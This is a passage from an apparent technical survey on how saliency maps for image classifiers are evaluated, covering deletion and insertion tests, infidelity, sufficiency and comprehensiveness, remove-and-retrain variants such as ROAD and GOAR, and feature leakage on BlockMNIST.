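In the deletion test, the experimenter ranks the pixels by their scores in the saliency map, replaces them with a constant value from highest to lowest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the classifier relies on the highest-scoring pixels, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

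Let $M_k$ be a mask that is 1 at the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let $r$ be the image that supplies the fill. The altered images are

$$x^{(k)}_{\text{del}} = (1 - M_k) \odot x + M_k \odot r, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}} = M_k \odot x + (1 - M_k) \odot r,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With $N$ pixels, each area is the average probability over the sequence:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{del}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}\big).$$

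In practice, experimenters change many pixels at a time. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps for images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 500 pixels per step.

Both areas depend only on how the scores rank the pixels, so these tests cannot check whether a pixel with a score of 0.8 matters twice as much as one with 0.4.

### Predicting the size of the change

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, does check the numbers. The experimenter draws a change $I$ from some chosen distribution, subtracts it from the image, and compares the drop in the output with the drop that the map predicts. With $s$ for the classifier's score for the predicted class (a logit or a probability) and $\phi$ for the attribution,

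$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The best infidelity score is zero. The formula multiplies each pixel's attribution by the amount the pixel changes, so it treats the attribution as a slope. The input gradient therefore has almost no infidelity when the changes are very small, but other attributions may do better for larger changes.

Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, treats the attributions as contributions. The experimenter picks random sets $S$ of $n$ pixels, replaces each set with baseline values, and correlates the drop in output with the set's total attribution:

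$$\mathrm{FC}(\phi) = \mathrm{corr}_S\Big(s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big),$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without the set $S$. The best value is 1. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* uses 100 random sets, each with 7,526 of the 150,528 values in a colour image, or about 5%.

### Evidence that is enough and evidence that is needed

DeYoung and colleagues devised sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text classifiers, with a selected set of words as the explanation. The same formulas work for any set $R$, such as the highest-scoring pixels of a map. If $x_R$ is the image with only $R$ left in it, then

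$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x_R), \qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}).$$

A low sufficiency value is good because it means $R$ alone preserves most of the score, while a high comprehensiveness value is good because it means the score falls without $R$.

These two measures can prefer opposite explanations even for a very simple function. Suppose that a classifier computes

$$s = 0.6 \cdot \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4 \cdot x_3$$

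and that removing a feature sets it to 0. We can think of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a dog's two ears, either of which will do, and of $x_3$ as its nose. At $(1, 1, 1)$ the score is 1.

| Feature | Score with only this feature | Loss (sufficiency) | Score without this feature | Loss (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (an ear) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ (the nose) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

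Sufficiency ranks the ear above the nose because an ear on its own supports more of the classifier's score, but comprehensiveness ranks the nose higher because removing one ear has little effect on the score while the other is visible.

This could not happen if each feature added a fixed amount $c_i$ to the output. Comprehensiveness would then be the sum of $c_i$ over $R$, sufficiency would be the total minus that sum, and the two would rank all sets of the same size identically. The maximum is not such a sum. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) calls this a non-additive interaction, meaning that the function is not a sum of parts that each leave out one of the interacting features. Such interactions are common in photographs, where many pixels carry the same information. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about gradients: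 a small change to a pixel can strongly affect the output even though the rest of the image contains the same evidence.

Insertion and deletion disagree in the same way. If a map ranks the features ear, nose, other ear, its insertion scores are 0.6, 1 and 1. They average 0.87, and no order does better. The same map's deletion scores, where lower is better, are 1, 0.6 and 0. Their average of 0.53 is the worst of any order, while the best order for deletion starts with the nose and averages 0.40. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), a benchmark for networks that label every pixel of an image, finds that insertion and deletion rank methods differently and that insertion tends to favour broader maps, so the benchmark does not rank methods by insertion alone.

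For the same function and attribution, the faithfulness correlation can be 1 or −1 depending on how many features the experimenter removes at a time. The attribution $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$ splits the credit for the ears equally. If the experimenter removes one feature at a time, the drops are 0, 0 and 0.4, and the correlation is 1. If the experimenter removes two at a time, the drop is 0.6 for the two ears and 0.4 for an ear and the nose. The attribution totals for these pairs are 0.6 and 0.7, so the correlation is −1.

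Infidelity also depends on which changes are tested. With one feature removed at a time, $(0, 0, 0.4)$ has an infidelity of 0 and $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$ has 0.06. With all three removed at once, the first has 0.36 and the second has 0.

Each measure therefore takes the map to make a different claim:

| Measure | What the experimenter does | Claim that the measure tests | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
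| Infidelity | Subtracts changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The attributions predict the size of each drop | Low |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random sets of pixels | Sets with higher total attribution cause larger drops | High |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the highlighted set | The score depends on this set | High |
| Deletion | Removes ever more of the top-ranked pixels | The score depends most on the pixels ranked first | Low |
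| Sufficiency | Keeps only the highlighted set | This set is enough to support the score | Low |
| Insertion | Restores ever more of the top-ranked pixels | The pixels ranked first are enough to recover the score | High |

### Choosing a claim to test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, think we should expect this disagreement. They break a measure of faithfulness into three components:

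$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. For infidelity, $\nu$ is the distribution of changes, $\ell$ is the negated squared prediction error, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the mean. For faithfulness correlation, $\nu$ picks random sets of a fixed size, $\ell$ records the drop and the set's total attribution, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the correlation.

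Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They also proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different one of the same three attributions first. Their proof uses a function of four features whose score never falls when a feature is added, so the rankings can differ even for an ordinary classifier.

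Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why measures disagree: researchers could have rival ideas of faithfulness, share an idea that leaves important details open, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue for the second, that faithfulness is incompletely specified. All eight measures check a claim about the model against the model's outputs, but the claims differ. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of scores could be read as predicting drops, ranking pixels or picking out a sufficient set. The example of the ears and the nose supports this argument because every number in it is exact, so better measurement would not make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree.

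On this view, the intended use has to justify the choice of measure. Their own example is credit, where US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the two interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor listed in the notice would. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

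They do not conclude that a notice should always rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any credit, as with the two ears.

Removing the snow from a wolf photo tests whether a classifier that separates wolves from huskies still predicts "wolf" without it, while keeping only the snow tests whether snow alone is enough for that prediction. If a benchmark averages the two results, its score doesn't show whether the snow is necessary or sufficient.

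### Testing the measures for reliability

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, approached disagreement as a measurement problem. They borrowed reliability tests from psychology, where a good questionnaire should give similar results whoever administers it. They treated each image as a rater, ranking the attribution methods by the quality of their maps for that image.

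They used a convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They compared the gradient, Input × Gradient, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), DeepSHAP (which estimates each pixel's average contribution across different sets of pixels) and an edge detector. Their main measure was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drop in probability as they remove pixels one by one. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and replaced them with the dataset's mean colour or with random colours.

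To measure how well the images agreed, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and that included the edge detector, which was easy to place. Without it, the highest was 0.37, and random colours instead of the mean reduced that value to 0.13. So the method with the best average may well not have the best map for the next image.

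The measures also agreed poorly with each other. For a given attribution method, the correlation across images between AOPC (most relevant pixels first) and a single-pixel version of faithfulness correlation was between 0.00 and 0.34. The order of removal mattered even more. Input × Gradient ranked best when Tomsett and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first and replaced them with the mean colour, but worst when they removed the least relevant pixels first. The edge detector was one of the two best methods in the second test, even though it does not use the classifier.

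Some of this disagreement is not measurement error. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that removing the least relevant pixels first produces the same images as an insertion test, in reverse order, if both use the same fill. The two removal orders therefore measure different properties, roughly comprehensiveness when the most relevant pixels go first and sufficiency when the least relevant do. Low agreement between images is also hard to interpret, because one method might really be better for frogs and another for trucks.

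But the edge detector's success is an artefact of the fill. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge map gives low scores to large blocks of uniform colour, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little information. Painting the mean colour along an edge only changes the edge's contrast and doesn't remove it. Neither effect has anything to do with what a map is meant to show. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of fill is part of that meaning or a source of error. For most users it is surely a source of error, since someone who asks whether the dog's face mattered has no particular replacement colour in mind.

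High reliability would not prove that a measure works, because a measure that always ranked methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of these tests, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes training the classifier differently to make the rankings more consistent, but this does not help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

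### Images unlike the training data

In all these tests, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs is given photographs with grey holes or blurred patches. Its score may drop because the evidence is gone, or because the image is unlike anything in the training data and the network responds to it unpredictably. The cause cannot be determined from the size of the drop.

The circle of radius 1 that we used to introduce the data manifold shows why. If we remove the first coordinate of the point $(0.6, 0.8)$ by setting it to 0, we get $(0, 0.8)$, which is 0.2 away from the circle. A classifier trained only on points near the circle could give almost any output there and still make no errors on realistic data.

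An altered image can also contain new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. A higher logit for "balloon" then lowers the probability of "dog" even if the evidence for a dog is intact. They therefore use a blurred background for insertion, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant fill, since a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that missing pixels are represented differently in the two halves of the benchmark.

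Tomsett and colleagues subtracted the average result for random removal orders, which corrects for some of the damage that any removal does. However, removing pixels in random order leaves scattered grey dots, while following a map that highlights solid regions leaves large grey patches. One kind of damage may look much less like the network's training images than the other.

A more principled option is to fill the gap with something realistic. Sarpong and Commey contrast the usual approach, which replaces missing features with reference values, with the average output over realistic inputs that match the features still present:

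$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The two generally agree only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Averaging over realistic inputs keeps the images on the data manifold, but it requires estimating the missing pixels, for instance with a generative model.

Realistic fills can also hide a classifier's reliance on a feature. If the experimenter deletes one eye from a photograph of a face, any plausible completion will contain an eye in that place, so the score will hardly change even if the classifier relies heavily on that eye. The result then shows how much information the eye adds to the rest of the image, not whether the network uses it.

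Vision transformers also allow attention masking, which excludes patches from the network's calculation so that they need no fill. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast MRI scans, considers this the most principled way to remove image content. In that study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two best deletion results with every replacement strategy, but their order varied. However, a network trained on complete images may never have encountered missing patches, so masked inputs can still be unfamiliar to it. Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on the altered images, but the test then evaluates a different classifier.

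### How current methods score

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, report one of the larger recent comparisons. They explained the top prediction of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and they repeated the tests with a black, a mean-coloured and a blurred fill. These are some of their results:

| Method | How it makes a map | Deletion, average of three fills | Insertion, average of three fills | Insertion, black fill | Insertion, blurred fill |
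|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Weights internal feature maps by gradients | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.456 | 0.550 |
| Integrated Gradients | Sums gradients from a baseline | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.506 | 0.614 |
| LeGrad | Uses gradients of the attention scores | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.519 | 0.624 |
| TIS | Runs the transformer on subsets of patches | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.598 | 0.688 |
| MDA | Searches for the patch order that scores best | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.577 | 0.656 |
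| AHA | Trains a second network to draw maps that score well | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.569 | 0.666 |
| AHA, refined | Adjusts that network to each image in three steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.601 | 0.710 |

AHA is Schinagl and colleagues' own method, and its refined version comes first in every column. The order of the other methods can change with the fill. MDA beats unrefined AHA on insertion with a black fill but loses to it with a blurred one. Changing the fill from black to blurred raises the score for Integrated Gradients by 0.11, which is more than the 0.09 gap between it and TIS with a black fill. An insertion score therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the fill, and scores from papers that use different fills are not comparable.

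The choice of images may also matter. Schinagl and colleagues repeated the comparison using the procedure from the paper that introduced MDA, which uses 5,000 images that the classifier labels with high confidence, a blur adapted to each image for insertion, and a black fill for deletion. MDA then scored 0.856 on insertion and TIS scored 0.761, whereas TIS had scored higher on the full set. Because the images and the fill both changed, the results do not show which change reversed the order.

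The results also depend on the type of classifier. Grad-CAM is last in the table, but on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, it had the highest insertion score, 0.627 against 0.608 for refined AHA. Its deletion score was much worse, 0.275 against 0.158. Grad-CAM's coarse maps often spread into the background, which fits the finding that insertion favours broad maps.

The table, like the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, doesn't include an edge detector for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of a score such as 0.6 comes from simply marking prominent objects.

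### Optimising a map for its own test

AHA and MDA have an obvious advantage because they optimise deletion and insertion. AHA trains its map-drawing network to minimise the deletion area minus the insertion area, plus a small penalty for isolated peaks. Ranking pixels is a discrete operation with no useful gradient, so Schinagl and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation during training.

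Other methods are circular to a lesser degree. RISE scores a pixel by the average probability of the class over random masks that leave the pixel visible, so its maps already record how the classifier reacts to hidden pixels. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes an even closer match between method and test for language models, where a method that sets features to zero and records the change in the prediction should in theory get the best possible score on deletion and insertion tests that measure the same change.

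Møller and colleagues argue that if these curves define faithfulness, and faithfulness is desirable, then directly optimising the curves is the principled way to get good maps. This is reasonable up to a point, just as it is reasonable to fit a regression by minimising the error used to judge it. They also prove that the order with the largest insertion area identifies the best set of pixels of every size, but only if these best sets are nested, so that, for example, the best 100 pixels include the best 99.

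When features interact, the best set of $k$ regions may not contain the best smaller sets. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, note that some evidence is useful only in combination, so building up a ranking one region at a time can miss it. They therefore search directly for a set of $k$ regions that preserves the prediction, scoring each candidate set by the classifier's output when only those regions are visible. This is again the quantity an insertion test measures.

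However, an optimiser can raise the score by exploiting the unrealistic images. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that if they optimised individual pixels, the map-drawing network could exploit fine-grained artefacts that target weaknesses of the particular classifier. They reduce this risk by ranking whole regions during training and by varying the size and position of the grid. These precautions are sensible, but grey or blurred regions are still unlike the training data.

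A high score is weaker evidence for a map optimised for the test than for one made without the test in mind. For the optimised map, it shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the map would predict the effect of other changes, such as replacing the background with a different realistic one.

Schinagl and colleagues therefore also used two measures that AHA does not optimise, ROAD and MAS. ROAD fills the removed regions with a noisy interpolation of their surroundings, so that their shape provides less information. Unrefined AHA scored best on ROAD (0.555, against 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA). MAS depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order, and on it MDA scored better than AHA (0.497 against 0.471). These results make it less likely that AHA merely exploits one kind of fill. But ROAD and MAS also alter the image according to the map and measure the output, so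 they share many of the weaknesses of deletion and insertion.

Another of their experiments is more independent, because they knew in advance what the classifier had learned. They added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and fine-tuned the classifier on the altered images. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. Before refinement, the map-drawing network, which they had trained for the original classifier, highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. This was inevitable, because the network doesn't use the classifier at that stage. Over up to five refinement steps, which use the fine-tuned classifier, the highlighted area moved towards the circle.

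## Retraining tests and images whose relevant region is known

Training a new classifier on photographs with regions deleted can keep unfamiliar holes from distorting a deletion test. Researchers can also make images in which only one region, such as the white circle on the sunglasses, reveals the class, and check whether the saliency map highlights that region.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which has four steps:

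1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier with the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting, using ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Low accuracy after retraining means that the attribution method found the pixels with the most information about the class.

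With 90% of pixels removed at random, a retrained network still classified 63.53% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.68% for intact images. Without retraining, the original network classified only 0.5% of the altered images correctly. Most of its drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from the loss of information.

These are the accuracies (in percent) of retrained networks after the removal of 90% of the pixels:

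| How the experimenters chose the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

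SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random removal. The gradient, IG and Guided Backpropagation did worse than both random removal and the edge detector, except that Guided Backpropagation slightly beat random removal on all three datasets when only 10% of pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the 10% of pixels that it ranked lowest reached 65.02% accuracy, almost as high as with intact photographs.

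The signs of the scores can explain that last, seemingly absurd number. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, so the lowest-ranked pixels were those with the most negative gradients, which may matter as much as those with the most positive ones. When they squared the scores of the gradient, IG and Guided Backpropagation before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random. The table therefore shows that a signed ranking is a bad way to extract information about important pixels from gradients, not that gradients contain no such information. Squaring alone doesn't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

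Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top pixels and removing the rest, which separated the methods much less clearly. On ImageNet, networks trained on the tenth of pixels that VarGrad ranked highest were less accurate than networks trained on a random tenth, even though VarGrad did best when the top pixels were removed. So retraining does not resolve the conflict between necessary and sufficient evidence.

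### What retraining changes

ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by the left ear, and the map correctly marks it. If the left ear is removed from every photograph, the retrained network can learn to use the right ear, so its accuracy hardly falls and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and recommend testing several removal levels, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is removed.

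They defend retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Here $z$ determines the class, $\eta$ is noise that all the features share, and $\varepsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. The vector $a$ is nonzero in only four places, so the other twelve features contain no information about the class. Hooker and colleagues ranked those twelve first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, a linear model quickly lost accuracy as they removed the top-ranked features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed all twelve.

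They count this as a success for ROAR, but the original linear model does use the twelve features. In a smaller example, let $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. Although $x_2$ alone carries no information about $z$, a good model subtracts it from $x_1$, because $x_1 - x_2 = z$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. In the 16-feature dataset, the twelve features help the model cancel the shared noise, so removing them makes its predictions worse. The retrained model still predicts well because it can cancel the noise using only the four informative features.

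ROAR measures how much a new model can still learn about the class from the remaining pixels, so a map that accurately describes the original model can still score badly.

### When the gap reveals the class

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another way a good map can fail ROAR. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good map marks the object, and ROAR covers it with grey. The retrained network can then infer the class from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

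On CIFAR-10, a network trained on masks alone, which record only the positions of the removed pixels, reached almost 80% accuracy for some attribution methods. A network trained on the full images reached 85%.

Rong and colleagues analyse the problem with mutual information. $I(x'; C)$ measures how much the altered image $x'$ reduces uncertainty about the class $C$, and higher values generally allow higher accuracy. With $M$ for the mask,

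$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the fill is a single fixed colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the altered image, so the third term is zero and the information in the mask's shape counts in full.

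Remove-and-debias (ROAD) makes the mask hard to find. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each direct neighbour by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12, and adds a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

The new fill greatly changed the rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. With a fixed fill and retraining, the ranking from removing the most relevant pixels first was unrelated to the ranking from removing the least relevant first (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, it raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining, so it tests the original network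 again, and the time for evaluating one method fell from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Even when the mask is hidden, some regions are easier to reconstruct than others. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) used ROAR on the bird photographs of CUB-200 to compare two ways of removing pixels without an attribution map. With half of the pixels removed, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 28.2% if they formed a single random rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Removing scattered pixels has little effect on accuracy because their neighbours contain much the same information. Methods whose maps have large solid regions therefore have an advantage, whether or not the regions are the right ones.

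Song and colleagues then smoothed real attribution maps with two simple filters. Each filter improved the average ROAR or ROAD result in at least 74 of 81 comparisons. Smoothing uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier, but this doesn't prove that the smoothed maps are worse explanations. Averaging several thermometer readings also adds no information, yet it gives a better estimate of the temperature. The rectangles are stronger evidence because they have no connection with any classifier.

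They also measured how smooth each method's maps were before any filtering. In a linear fit, smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. This casts doubt on how much we can learn about the classifier from the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread widely over the image.

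### Moving an image instead of removing pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to removing pixels at all. A pixel keeps all its information until it is removed, so the relative sizes of the attribution scores hardly matter. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. Only the attribution $(1, 2)$ points along this difference, but $(2, 1)$ gets the same ROAR result because the classes become indistinguishable only when both pixels are removed.

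GOAR treats the attribution $v$ as a direction and moves the image $x$ to $x - v$. This usually takes the image off the data manifold, and a retrained network could recognise the class from the unnatural traces of $v$. GOAR therefore adds a little noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into realistic images. This should bring the image back close to the manifold. The experimenter retrains the classifier at increasing strengths of $v$ and counts every image misclassified at least once. The count is cumulative because an image that moves far enough can pass the other class and become recognisable again.

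Park and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 64 features, where they knew the direction that separates the classes. GOAR gave better scores to attributions closer to that direction, while ROAR and ROAD scores did not separate good attributions from noisy ones. On Adult, a census dataset, they took the true feature weights from an interpretable model. GOAR's results correlated at 0.97 with the overlap between the attribution's top features and the true ones, and ROAR's correlated at −0.75. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best under GOAR. Without the diffusion step, every method did worse than a random direction, and the retrained networks' gradients showed grid-like patterns.

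Besides taking computing time, the diffusion step discards whatever part of the attribution points off the manifold, even if the classifier responds strongly to that part. A faithful map of such a classifier can therefore score badly. GOAR also moves images along IG's attributions, although these are contributions and it is not obvious that they can be treated as directions. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable for ranking individual pixels.

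### Do large gradients mark informative pixels?

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) used retraining to test the common assumption that pixels with larger absolute gradients are more relevant to the prediction. Because it ranks pixels by absolute gradient, its results do not have the sign problem in the ROAR table.

For an attribution method $\mathcal{A}$, let $\mathcal{A}^{\text{top}}_k$ keep the top $k$ percent of the pixels in each image and set the rest to zero, and let $\mathcal{A}^{\text{bot}}_k$ do the same for the bottom $k$ percent. The predictive power of either is the best accuracy that a network with architecture $M$ can reach on the resulting images. Shah and colleagues estimate it by retraining, and define

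$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}_M(\mathcal{A}, k) = \mathrm{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}^{\text{top}}_k) - \mathrm{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}^{\text{bot}}_k).$$

If retrained networks reach 70% accuracy with the top pixels and 60% with the bottom ones, DiffROAR is 0.10. A random ranking gives 0 on average. A negative value means the pixels with small gradients are more informative than those with large ones.

The experiments compared standard networks with adversarially trained (robust) ones, which learn from images altered by small changes chosen to maximize the network's error. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers. ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

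| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR after standard training | DiffROAR after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive for every $k$ below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at $k = 10\%$ |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | No better than random for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Largely positive |
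| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Largely positive |

Allowing larger changes during adversarial training increased DiffROAR on all four datasets.

The advantage of robust networks over standard ResNets, whose values are negative, could be partly an artefact. If a robust network's gradient traces the outline of the object, the outline of the kept pixels may itself reveal the class, and setting the other pixels to zero doesn't hide it. However, Shah and colleagues report similar, though less consistent, results without retraining. They also recognised that such tests can't be conclusive as long as nobody knows which pixels the networks use, so they built a dataset where this is known in advance.

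### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for both classes. The signal block is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy on these images. Setting the whole null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were evidently classifying the digit. But the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

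Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of BlockMNIST called BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. On these images, the gradients of standard networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. The null block looked the same as before, but the digit never appeared at the bottom, so the null block's appearance alone cannot have caused the earlier result.

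They also proved that leakage can occur, using a simplified dataset. An input has $d$ blocks, and a class label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ determines the sign of a fixed vector $u^*$ in one of them:

$$x = [\eta g_1,\ \dots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \dots,\ \eta g_d].$$

The $g_i$ are random noise, and $\eta$ controls the amount of noise. The position $j$ is random within the first half of the blocks, so the second half never contains a signal. The theorem covers networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLUs and noise below $1/(10d)$. It shows that some maximum-margin classifier (one whose lowest score for the correct class is as high as possible) has a gradient that is equally long and nonzero in every block of the first half, and zero in the second half. The gradient shows where a signal can occur in the dataset, but not where it is in a given input.

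The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but not that training will always find it. Chizat and Bach had shown that gradient descent leads to a maximum-margin classifier if it converges, but more than one such classifier could exist. Shah and colleagues therefore trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on inputs made of ten single-number blocks. The standard network's gradient gave equal weight to all five possible signal positions, consistent with the theorem, while the robust network's gradient highlighted the correct one.

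A linear model shows why leakage isn't a mistake in the gradient. Suppose the signal is $+1$ or $-1$ in one of the first two positions of a four-number input, and the classifier computes $f = x_1 + x_2$. For the input $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ the gradient is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. The gradient is correct about the second position, because putting $-1$ there would reduce the score to zero. But all the evidence for this prediction is in the first position, and Input × Gradient, which measures contribution rather than sensitivity, gives $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. Multiplying by the input would not be enough for BlockMNIST, however, because the null block also has bright pixels.

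BlockMNIST therefore gives good reason not to assume that a standard network's gradient map shows where the evidence in an image is. We can't tell much from it about how often leakage occurs in photographs, where objects can appear anywhere but the background is often informative too.

### Scoring maps against object masks

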